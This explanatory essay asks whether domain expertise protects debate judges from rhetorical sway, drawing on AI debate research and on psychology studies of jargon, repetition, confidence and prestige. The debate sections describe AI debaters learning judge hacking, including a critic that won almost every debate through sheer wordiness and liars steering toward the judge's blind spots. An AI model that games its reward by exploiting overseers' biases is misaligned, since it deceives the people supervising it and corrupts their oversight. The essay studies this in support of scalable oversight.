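# Whether domain expertise protects judges from rhetorical sway

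## What would it mean for expertise to protect a judge from rhetoric?

Debate training is a way to train AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer. Two systems argue for opposing answers, a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to supervise systems more capable than the people overseeing them, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

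Judges respond to more than evidence. Fluency, length, technical vocabulary and a confident tone can all sway a verdict, and a system trained on verdicts will learn whatever sways them. One proposed remedy is to use judges who know the subject. This is probably partly right, but "experts resist rhetoric" can mean several things, and a study can support one without bearing on the others.

### How a verdict becomes a lesson

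In the basic game, both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of the passport, but can see that it matters once a debater raises it. Debate could therefore help a judge reach answers beyond the judge's own knowledge.

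In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate at Google DeepMind, using competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts determine the reward. One model plays both debaters. As Alice, it writes a solution, and as Bob, it writes a critique arguing that the solution is wrong. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that earned more reward. The researchers had the right answers but didn't use them to set the debaters' reward, because debate matters most where nobody knows the right answer.

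So a debater learns about the truth only through the judge. Random errors by the judge do fairly little harm, since they tend to cancel out over thousands of debates. Consistent errors do more. If a judge regularly sides with long critiques when in doubt, long critiques get more reward and Bob writes more of them. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic grew so wordy that it won on almost every problem. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists sources of consistent error in people: idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

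In *Writeup*, an account of human debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argue that a physicist hired to answer physics questions will give lazy, wrong answers if the pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. The corresponding failure in AI training is judge hacking, where a system wins verdicts through the judge's errors without getting more answers right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe it as systems learning to exploit the prior beliefs, intuitions and biases that people rely on when they judge.

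Rhetoric does more harm when it persuades a judge to accept a wrong answer than when it persuades a judge to reject a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that endorsing a wrong answer teaches the system being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues to the judge for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. There is no opponent with a reason to point out that an impressive paragraph is mostly padding. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran every question once with an adviser defending the right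 answer and once with an adviser defending the wrong one, so half of the advice was bad by design. This may be unfair to consultancy, because a model can argue badly when it has to defend an answer it would not have given. Elasky and colleagues therefore used an "open" version, in which the adviser works out its own answer and then defends it.

### The same evidence in two styles

Barnes and colleagues tried out their debates on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One of them concerns an ice cube, with a large air bubble inside it, floating in water: when it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay where it is? It stays where it is. Now suppose a debater has to argue that it falls. A plain version might run:

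> The level falls. The bubble takes up room under the water, and that room disappears when the ice melts.

A dressed-up version might run:

> The level unquestionably falls. As anyone trained in hydrostatics will recognise, the entrained gas phase contributes to the submerged volume of the composite body, and this volumetric contribution vanishes entirely upon the solid–liquid phase transition.

Both versions give the judge the same single reason, that the bubble takes up room and then stops doing so. The second adds length, jargon, certainty and a hint of credentials. These are presentation cues, features of how someone puts an argument that can move a judge without adding evidence. Rhetorical sway is the change these cues cause in the verdict. If 40 of 100 judges would accept the first version and 50 would accept the second, the ten additional acceptances are due to rhetorical sway.

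Both versions also wrongly treat the bubble's volume as relevant. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and melting doesn't change that weight. A judge who knows this can reject either version, but one who doesn't has to rely on other cues, and the second version contains many of them.

Separating presentation from evidence takes more care in an experiment than in a made-up example. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write debates about short detective stories, then rewrite one side's speeches to be wordier, use more forensic and legal jargon, rely on a logical fallacy, or follow an early framing of the case. The story limited the facts available to both sides. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, which let the researchers distinguish persuasion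 from correctness. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side. However, the wordier speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so they differed in a little more than length, and a fallacy is a fault in the argument itself. Jargon, confidence and padding that adds no new reasons are clearer examples of a change in presentation alone.

### Who counts as an expert

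Domain expertise is tested or credentialed knowledge of the subject under dispute, which is physics in the ice cube example. Judging experience is practice in evaluating arguments or debates on any subject, which debate coaches and trial judges have. General education differs from both, since a historian with a doctorate may read more carefully than most people and still know nothing about buoyancy.

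Barnes and colleagues first used judges from an online labour market, but worried about the quality of their work and switched to "very smart and motivated judges" who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still did not work reliably. The new judges' intelligence and effort did not make up for their unfamiliarity with the physics, at least under the loose debate rules used at the time.

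Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn that "judge ability is not the same as knowledge." They cite evidence that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, and suggest that skill in evaluating arguments might. They also note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, although other evidence links domain expertise to less bias. If that is right, recruiting experts is not the same as recruiting good judges, though the two groups overlap.

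Researchers studying expertise therefore have to specify which competence they measured. Liu and colleagues asked participants separately about their education, professional roles, experience judging debates, experience taking part in them, and familiarity with detective puzzles. Researchers who only recruit "professionals" and find them steadier than students cannot tell which part of the professionals' background made them steadier.

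In the debate literature, "expert" can mean someone with access to a source. Khan and colleagues' "experts" are models that can read a story the judge cannot see, and an "expert judge" is a judge who can also read it. We can learn little from this about how years of study affect someone's response to jargon. Most debate experiments with people also deliberately leave out domain experts. Carro and colleagues built their questions around ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, and recruited people without expertise in them, because debate is meant for situations where people have to assess matters outside their own field. Expert judges could not cover every such situation, since, as Irving and Askell observe, some questions may need more specialisms than any one person has, or deeper expertise than any human has.

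### Choosing judges or teaching them

In 2018, Irving and colleagues' immediate concern was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their possible interventions included identifying better judges and giving them more weight, and helping people judge better through teaching or practice. They had in mind selecting judges by traits such as cognitive ability and open-mindedness, which psychologists had linked to weaker belief bias. Selecting by subject knowledge is a different rule, with the practical advantage that a degree or professional licence is easier to check than open-mindedness.

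The teaching remedy is debiasing training, which is instruction, practice or feedback meant to make judges give less weight to presentation cues. Irving and Askell find forecasting research encouraging. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professional forecasters, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. Irving and Askell imagine a similar programme to find, train or assemble "superjudges" for debate. The analogy is suggestive, but forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, while debate judges in the cases that matter never do. Their feedback would have to come from practice questions with known answers.

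A judge who knows about buoyancy can see the flaw in both ice-cube arguments. A judge who has only learned to discount jargon will find the second argument no more convincing than the first, but will still be as ignorant of buoyancy as before. Knowledge may also reduce the influence of jargon, because a judge who can check a claim has less need to rely on how it sounds. But being able to check a claim does not guarantee that a judge will do so, and an expert who reads quickly may rely on the same impressions as everyone else. Elasky and colleagues draw a related distinction for AI judges, between treating a critic's speech as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarise.

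### A toy model with four judges

A small model helps to keep the possibilities apart. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *s* be the pull of the evidence on this judge toward the right answer, *b* the weight that this judge gives to presentation, and *r* the presentation advantage of the debater on the wrong side. Then:

log-odds of a correct verdict = *s* − *b* × *r*

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means a coin flip, 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance, and a negative value means that the judge is wrong more often than right. The probability of a correct verdict is 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *br*)). The value of *s* depends on the judge as well as the question, since the same fact has more influence on someone who understands it.

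In a hypothetical case, a novice and an expert give presentation the same weight, and debiasing training then cuts that weight to a quarter of its original size for both.

| Judge | *s* | *b* | Correct at *r* = 0 | Correct at *r* = 1 | Correct at *r* = 5 | Break-even *r* (*s*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 17% | 1 |
| Expert | 2.0 | 0.4 | 88% | 83% | 50% | 5 |
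| Trained novice | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60% | 57% | 48% | 4 |
| Trained expert | 2.0 | 0.1 | 88% | 87% | 82% | 20 |

The last column gives the point at which the pull of presentation equals the pull of the evidence. Past it, the wrong side wins more often than it loses. Irving and Askell have a similar intuition that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, so it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. In the toy model, the threshold depends on the debaters, so a judge who is good enough at *r* = 1 may not be good enough at *r* = 5.

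With one unit of presentation against them, the novice is guessing and the expert is usually right. With five units, the expert is guessing too, and does about as well as the trained novice. The untrained expert is the better of those two judges until *r* reaches about 5.3. Above that the trained novice is better, though both are wrong more often than right. At *r* = 10, the untrained expert is right 12% of the time, the trained novice 35%, and the trained expert 73%. The effects of the remedies multiply, so making *s* five times as large and *b* a quarter as large raises the break-even point twentyfold. None of this shows which remedy is stronger in reality, since other starting values would change the order of the untrained expert and the trained novice.

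The model has a standard form, and researchers can estimate *b*. Liu and colleagues fitted a regression of the same kind and found a coefficient of 0.366 in log-odds for having the rewritten speeches on one's side. Arena, which ranks chatbots by letting people vote between pairs of answers, includes style features such as answer length, headers and lists in its regression so that style is not mistaken for ability. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a later version, with fitted weights of 0.2381 for answer length and 0.0290 for headers. Khan and colleagues measured debaters' persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess, which is log-odds in different units. On that scale, the five units of presentation that reduce the expert's accuracy to chance correspond to a rating gap of roughly 350 points.

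The model also uses a single *b*, but a judge surely has a different one for each cue, and someone immune to jargon may still defer to a famous name. Presentation can reduce *s* directly, when dense wording hides a flaw that the judge would have caught in plain prose. An expert who reads the jargon fluently would then have an advantage that a fixed *s* does not capture. Finally, *s* can be negative. If experts in a field share a false belief, the evidence as they read it favors the wrong answer, and a dishonest debater can persuade them without rhetoric.

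### More accurate, less sensitive, harder to exploit

The claim that experts are more accurate concerns their verdicts at whatever level of rhetoric a study used. The claim that they weigh presentation less concerns *b*. The claim that they are harder to exploit concerns *s*/*b*, which is how much rhetoric a dishonest debater needs before the judge's verdicts favour the wrong side.

The novice and the untrained expert show how the first can be true and the second false. At *r* = 1, the expert is right 83% of the time and the novice 50%, with the same *b*. The expert is also five times harder to exploit, purely because evidence influences the expert's judgment more. So expertise could be worth having even if it gave no immunity to rhetoric. It could even make people more sensitive to rhetoric, for instance if a well-placed technical term impresses only those who recognise it. With *s* at 2.0,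 the expert would be easier to exploit than the novice only if the expert's *b* exceeded 2.0, five times the novice's.

Sensitivity is also easy to misread from percentages. When *r* goes from 0 to 1, the novice drops from 60% to 50% and the expert from 88% to 83%. Both lose 0.4 in log-odds, so a researcher who compared the drops of ten and five points would wrongly report that experts are half as susceptible. The expert's percentage falls less because it starts closer to 100%, where the curve is flatter. An extra unit of presentation lowers *p*, the chance of a correct verdict, by roughly *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. When *r* goes from 4 to 5, the expert also falls from 60% to 50%, because expertise in this example offsets four units of presentation without changing the effect of each additional unit.

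Training rewards verdicts and not log-odds, so the flat stretch does protect the expert as long as *r* stays within it. A first unit of polish gains the dishonest debater five points against the expert and ten against the novice, so the debater has less incentive to learn polish when facing the expert. The incentive grows as *r* rises, however, and peaks at the expert's break-even point. How far *r* rises depends partly on the opponent, since *r* is a difference between two debaters. If the honest debater learns to present its case equally well, *r* stays near zero and the judge's *b* hardly matters. In a consultancy, there is no opponent to keep *r* low.

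To separate sensitivity from accuracy, a study needs to present the same evidence in at least two styles to both experts and novices. It then has to compare the groups in log-odds, or give the experts harder questions so that both groups start from similar accuracy. A single right-or-wrong verdict per debate is a coarse measure for this. *Can we trust the judge?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes treating each subclaim in a debate as a separate trial, and measuring how well the judge tells true from false and how well the judge's confidence tracks that ability.

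A judge's average accuracy does not fully measure how exploitable the judge is, because debaters can steer toward the questions the judge gets wrong. The alignment team at UK AISI assumes that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of queries, and asks whether someone who could choose that fraction could flip the final answer. Irving and colleagues' first experiment is a small example. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With random pixels, the errors had been scattered across the digits, but under debate they clustered on 8 and 9, because a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A human expert who is right on 95% of questions could have the same problem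 if the errors all fall on a kind of question that a debater can learn to steer toward.

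## Are experts less moved by fluent, technical or confident language?

Psychologists who study persuasion have good theoretical reasons to expect presentation to sway experts less. Experiments support this best for irrelevant technical language, at least when it comes from the expert's own field. The support is weaker for repetition, which can sway people even when they know a claim is false, and researchers have hardly tested whether confident language sways experts.

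### Why knowledge should help, and how it could fail to

In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s, "elaboration" means thinking through the content of a message. People who elaborate respond mainly to how good the arguments are, while those who don't rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials. Elaboration requires motivation and ability.

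In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the effect of motivation by giving students a case for a compulsory exam before graduation. Students who thought the exam would apply to them responded mostly to the quality of the arguments. Those who thought it was ten years away responded more to whether the case came from a national commission or a high-school class.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar, but in it people can examine an argument and use rules of thumb at the same time, such as assuming that a long argument is a strong one. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler tested this rule in 1985 with a message about the environment. Students who could recall little about the subject were more persuaded by a longer message, while those who could recall a lot responded more to the quality of its arguments. None of the students were experts, but both models predict the same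 pattern for experts.

Expertise contributes to ability, one half of the theory. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to correct biased judgment, treats training in a subject as one way to raise ability. It cites evidence that social science students improved more in statistical reasoning during college than humanities or natural science students. But a degree does not motivate a judge who has already seen dozens of debates that day.

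Chaiken's model also suggests that experts might be more easily swayed, because people stop examining a message once they feel sure enough of their conclusion, and an expert may feel sure sooner. Quick judgments are not necessarily careless. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* summarises research on expert cognition which finds that experts make more discerning judgments with the same or less time and effort, often almost automatically. But an expert who judges by recognition could also accept a false claim without further examination because its vocabulary is familiar. People tend to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, and a false claim written in an expert's own vocabulary is easier for the expert to read than for a novice.

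Experts also have opinions about their subject. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments, each with about 150 laypeople, who thought better of a brain-scan study when its result fitted their views on the death penalty or abortion. The paper cites earlier work by Koehler that found a similar tendency in scientists judging research. In the toy model, this bias would act on *s*, the pull of the evidence, not on *b*.

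### An irrelevant sentence about the brain

The best-known test of technical language is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, which Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it from −3 to +3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Half of the good explanations and half of the bad ones also included a logically irrelevant statement that brain scans trace the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

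Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. The students had learned some neuroscience and were still swayed by the irrelevant material, so a little knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the effect.

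In *Critiquing a Classic*, a blog post about the experiment, Neuroskeptic puts the effect at about one point on the seven-point scale and raises several problems. The explanations with neuroscience were longer and contained two explanations instead of one, so readers may have been responding to length or complexity. The groups may have differed in education, intelligence or interests as well as in knowledge of neuroscience. The experts' mean age was 27, against about 20 for the other groups, so many of them were probably early in their careers. Several later experiments found that length alone does not explain the effect, which largely answers the objection about length. The objection about the groups applies to almost every comparison between experts and novices.

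The experts were also judging psychology findings with added jargon from neuroscience, a field they knew. Knowing the field that the jargon comes from may be what protects a reader. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) points to a similar effect of bogus mathematics. In 2012, Kimmo Eriksson gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology, and added a sentence with a meaningless equation to one of them. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not. They presumably knew no more anthropology than the others, but they were used to equations.

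### Less impressed, but no better at spotting a bad explanation

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of the same idea in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. They recruited 430 people online, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, and showed each up to four explanations, one of each type. Their edited materials put the neuroscience in a separate sentence, so the wording of the explanation itself stayed the same.

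The irrelevant sentence raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. The regression is in log-odds, like the toy model, so its coefficients give an estimate of the sentence's effect at each level:

| Highest level reached | People | Effect of the irrelevant sentence (log-odds of a higher rating) |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | +1.01 |
| High school diploma | 124 | +0.70 |
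| University degree | 112 | +0.39 |
| Natural science degree | 73 | +0.09 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.22 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in those fields | 51 | −0.53 |

Good explanations scored 0.70 higher than bad ones. Among people with a high school diploma, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised an explanation's score by as much. It had almost no effect among people with a natural science degree, and it lowered the score among professors.

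These estimates assume that each additional level of qualification changes the effect by the same amount, which is a strong assumption for such a mixed set of qualifications. The lower levels measure general education and only the top two measure expertise in neuroscience, so part of the trend may be unrelated to domain knowledge. The ratings give some support to the negative estimates at the top, since the experts rated bad explanations lower when they included the neuroscience.

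Väth and colleagues predicted that experts would be better than novices at telling good explanations from bad ones, but found no significant interaction between expertise and the quality of the explanation. Some experts with years in academia gave a 2 or a 3 to explanations that only repeated the result. In the toy model's terms, the experts had a smaller *b* than the novices and, as far as the study could detect, about the same *s*. If that pattern held in debates, experts would be harder to mislead with jargon but no more accurate than novices when both sides wrote plainly.

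This finding is tentative because other data conflict with it. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that its expert participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of about 2.2 points, compared with about 0.7 across all participants in their own study. Only 84 of their participants were neuroscience experts, and ratings varied about as much among the 18 phenomena explained as between good and bad explanations, so a real advantage for experts could easily have gone undetected.

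Väth and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one reason the experts did poorly. They cite research on a "curse of expertise", in which experts overestimate how well they understand their own specialism. They also cite an experiment in which biology professors were less accurate on statements that contradicted basic principles of biology than on statements that fitted them. This explanation is similar to the concern that experts feel sure too early, but the study did not measure how long anyone spent reading.

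The new data also weaken the conclusion about partial knowledge. Between 2008 and 2022, the same research group gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates in Göttingen. On a scale from −2 to +2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. They rated the bad explanation about zero either way. Like Weisberg's experts, they marked the good explanation down when it included irrelevant neuroscience. However, this was only one item, taught in a lecture on good scientific practice, and results varied so much between classes that the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings. Weisberg's claim about neuroscience students is based on 22 people. Partial knowledge may be enough to resist this cue, and the evidence that it isn't is weak.

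Experts who rate a good explanation lower because it contains jargon are still responding to presentation. That is reasonable if the task is to rate explanations, since irrelevant material makes an explanation worse. In debate training, however, the judge has to decide which answer is right, and an irrelevant sentence about brain scans doesn't make a correct answer wrong. Such a judge would teach honest debaters to leave out irrelevant jargon, which seems harmless, but they might also penalise an honest debater whose technical detail only looked irrelevant.

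### How strong is the effect in the first place?

Expertise can protect judges from the pull of irrelevant science only if such science reliably impresses laypeople. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild but statistically clear effect on laypeople. The effect is stronger on how satisfied readers feel with an explanation than on mock jurors' verdicts, which are closer to what a debate judge decides.

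Related effects have replicated less well. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported that people prefer explanations containing irrelevant language from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, ran three preregistered online experiments with similar and in some cases identical materials, and could not reproduce the effect. They suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several studies that failed to confirm an early finding that brain images make research seem more credible.

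All of these experiments used fixed texts that researchers wrote by hand, usually with one added sentence. A weak effect from one sentence does not rule out a stronger one from a debater who tries thousands of phrasings and keeps the ones that win. Experts are probably less moved by a given piece of irrelevant jargon, though the effect they resist may be fairly small.

### Repetition and things people already know

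Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, and people then rate it as more true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It matters for debate because a debater can restate the same claim in every turn. The usual assumption was that knowledge limits the effect, so that nobody would come to believe the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by reading it twice.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) tested whether knowing the facts protects people from believing repeated falsehoods. The first experiment used published norms for how many people know each fact, and afterwards tested what each participant knew. Repetition made false statements seem truer even when participants knew the right answer. The researchers call this "knowledge neglect", meaning that people sometimes don't use knowledge they have.

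In a second experiment they compared two accounts of what happens when someone reads a false statement. In the first account, the reader searches memory, and ease of processing matters only if the search finds nothing. In the second, the reader sometimes goes by ease without searching at all. Let *k* be the chance that the reader can retrieve the right answer, *f* the chance of going by ease, and *g* the chance of guessing "true" when neither settles it. The chance of wrongly accepting the statement is then:

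- knowledge first: (1 − *k*) × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *g*]
- ease first: *f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *k*) × *g*

An illustrative reader might know 90% of the facts (*k* = 0.9), go by ease 20% of the time (*f* = 0.2) and otherwise guess evenly. This reader accepts 6% of false statements on the first account and 24% on the second. For a perfect expert (*k* = 1), the rate falls to zero on the first account but only to 20% on the second, where more knowledge can't bring errors below *f* because the reader doesn't consult it when going by ease. The second account fitted the data better, although *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since revisited the question.

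If the second account is right about debate judges, selecting them by credentials is a weaker safeguard, because credentials raise *k* and may leave *f* unchanged. But Fazio and colleagues tested ordinary people on general knowledge, such as which ocean is largest, rather than specialists on their own fields. Specialists know many connected facts about their field, so a false claim may conflict with several of them at once. Participants in these experiments also rate isolated statements, usually quickly and with little at stake, and a higher truth rating does not amount to a settled belief. A judge who spends an hour on a debate has more chances to check.

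Evidence on deeper knowledge is sparse and mixed. Arkes, Hackett and Boehm reported in 1989 that repetition also made statements seem truer on subjects that participants considered themselves knowledgeable about. Because participants rated their own knowledge, this is evidence about perceived expertise more than actual expertise. Brashier's 2018 doctoral dissertation at Duke University, however, suggests that older adults' lifetime of accumulated knowledge may protect them from being misled by how easy a claim is to process. Neither study tested credentialed specialists reading false claims in their own field.

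### Confidence

Price and Stone described a "confidence heuristic" in 2004. Their participants compared hypothetical financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. They tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme estimates, even though that adviser was overconfident. People seem to infer that someone who sounds sure knows more. This is often sensible, since knowledgeable people tend to be surer of what they know, but an AI debater can easily sound sure of anything.

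Confidence sways listeners less once they can check it against the speaker's record. In experiments published by Tenney and colleagues in 2007, mock jurors at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When both witnesses turned out to have made an error, the jurors found the one who had been unsure about the mistaken point more credible. Good calibration, or being confident only to the extent that one is right, mattered more than confidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to expose such errors, but the judge still has to recognise them, and expertise would plausibly help with that.

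However, neither experiment recruited experts in the subject under discussion. In the "Dr. Fox" lecture, an actor gave an empty talk to professionals who approved of it, but they were not specialists in its topic. Studies of physicians reading AI advice do use specialists, but they don't separate the effect of confidence from that of authority.

The nearest evidence concerns bold and cautious wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a flat generalisation ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". On five-point scales, hedging lowered credibility by 0.14 and the perceived breadth of the claim by 0.30, averaged over all participants, including two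 AI models. Past-tense claims also seemed narrower, but slightly more credible than the flat generalisations, which were the boldest of the three forms.

Laypeople found the unqualified generalisations broader and more credible than most of the scientists did. Scientists may discount bold wording, or they may just be more sceptical of research conclusions regardless of wording. The AI models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the generalisations even more highly than laypeople did, which matters when AI models serve as debate judges.

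Scientists also showed little sign of being especially wary of bold claims from their own field. Psychologists rated psychology's generalisations as narrower and less credible than those of biomedicine, but *Generics in science communication* reports no significant interaction with expertise on either measure, so this difference can't be attributed to their knowledge of psychology. When asked how likely they were to read more about a finding, share it or use it, biomedical researchers favoured biomedical claims even more strongly than psychologists did.

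## Do experts follow authority and wrong advice in their own field?

Experts often defer to authority and follow wrong advice, even in their own field. Reviewers have judged the same paper very differently depending on which author's name they saw, and radiologists with more than fifteen years of practice have followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experience usually makes wrong advice less persuasive, but only one very small study suggests it can remove the effect. Authority and advice are harder to dismiss than an irrelevant sentence about the brain, because a famous author or a diagnostic system is usually worth listening to.

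### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of prestige with a finance paper by two authors at the same university. One was Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. The other was Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. A journal editor invited about 3,300 people who had recently published in finance journals to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to take part. The manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

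| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Changing the name from Smith, the laureate, to Inoua raised the log-odds of rejection by about 1.9, while the rewritten speeches in Liu and colleagues' detective debates moved verdicts by 0.37. The tasks are too different to compare strictly, but a laureate's name is clearly a strong cue.

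Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more often that the data supported the paper's conclusions, a judgment that should not depend on who wrote the paper. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good first impression raises later judgments. They doubt that reviewers were doing Smith a favour, since few would have known him and the paper's authors never learned who reviewed it.

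The experiment had no lay reviewers, so it can't show whether finance researchers resist prestige better than other people do. Among the researchers, those with more citations or longer careers were just as affected by the name as the rest. There was also no correct verdict on the paper, and the reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it. A plainly bad paper might have done badly under either name.

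In an earlier experiment, Kanu Okike and colleagues wrote a fake manuscript about communication during surgery and, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), planted five subtle errors in it. They named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as the authors. An orthopaedics journal sent it out, and 119 reviewers completed a review. The 62 who could see the names judged it significantly more favourably than those who could not, so prestige improved experts' opinion of a flawed paper.

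Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 real submissions to a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into a group that could see the authors' names and affiliations and a group that could not, and assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group. They estimated that, among reviewers who could see these details, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10, after adjusting for the other group's scores. The company effect was about as large as that of a paper being 0.92 standard deviations better.

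This estimate is uncertain because two blind reviews measure a paper's quality poorly. The scores of two blind reviewers for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers than those scores captured, the regression would attribute some of the effect of that extra quality to bias. Huber and colleagues avoid this problem because all their reviewers read the same paper. On the other hand, Tomkins and colleagues removed the names from the papers and showed them only on the reviewing website, which may have weakened the effect.

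Not every sign of prestige sways experts. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract from their own discipline. The abstract listed either a high-status American university or a lower-status one in the United States or elsewhere. The results rule out an average difference of more than about 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20, and the scientists' rank and research record made no detectable difference. A university is a weaker cue than a laureate's name, and someone rating an abstract in an online survey has little at stake. Still, the study is much larger than the others and suggests that the effect in *Nobel and novice* is near the top of the range for such effects.

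### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In medical experiments, the cue is a recommendation, and the researchers usually know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's own recommendations, and the other half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

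Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points overall and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis. These figures average over all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the gap on them would be twice as large.

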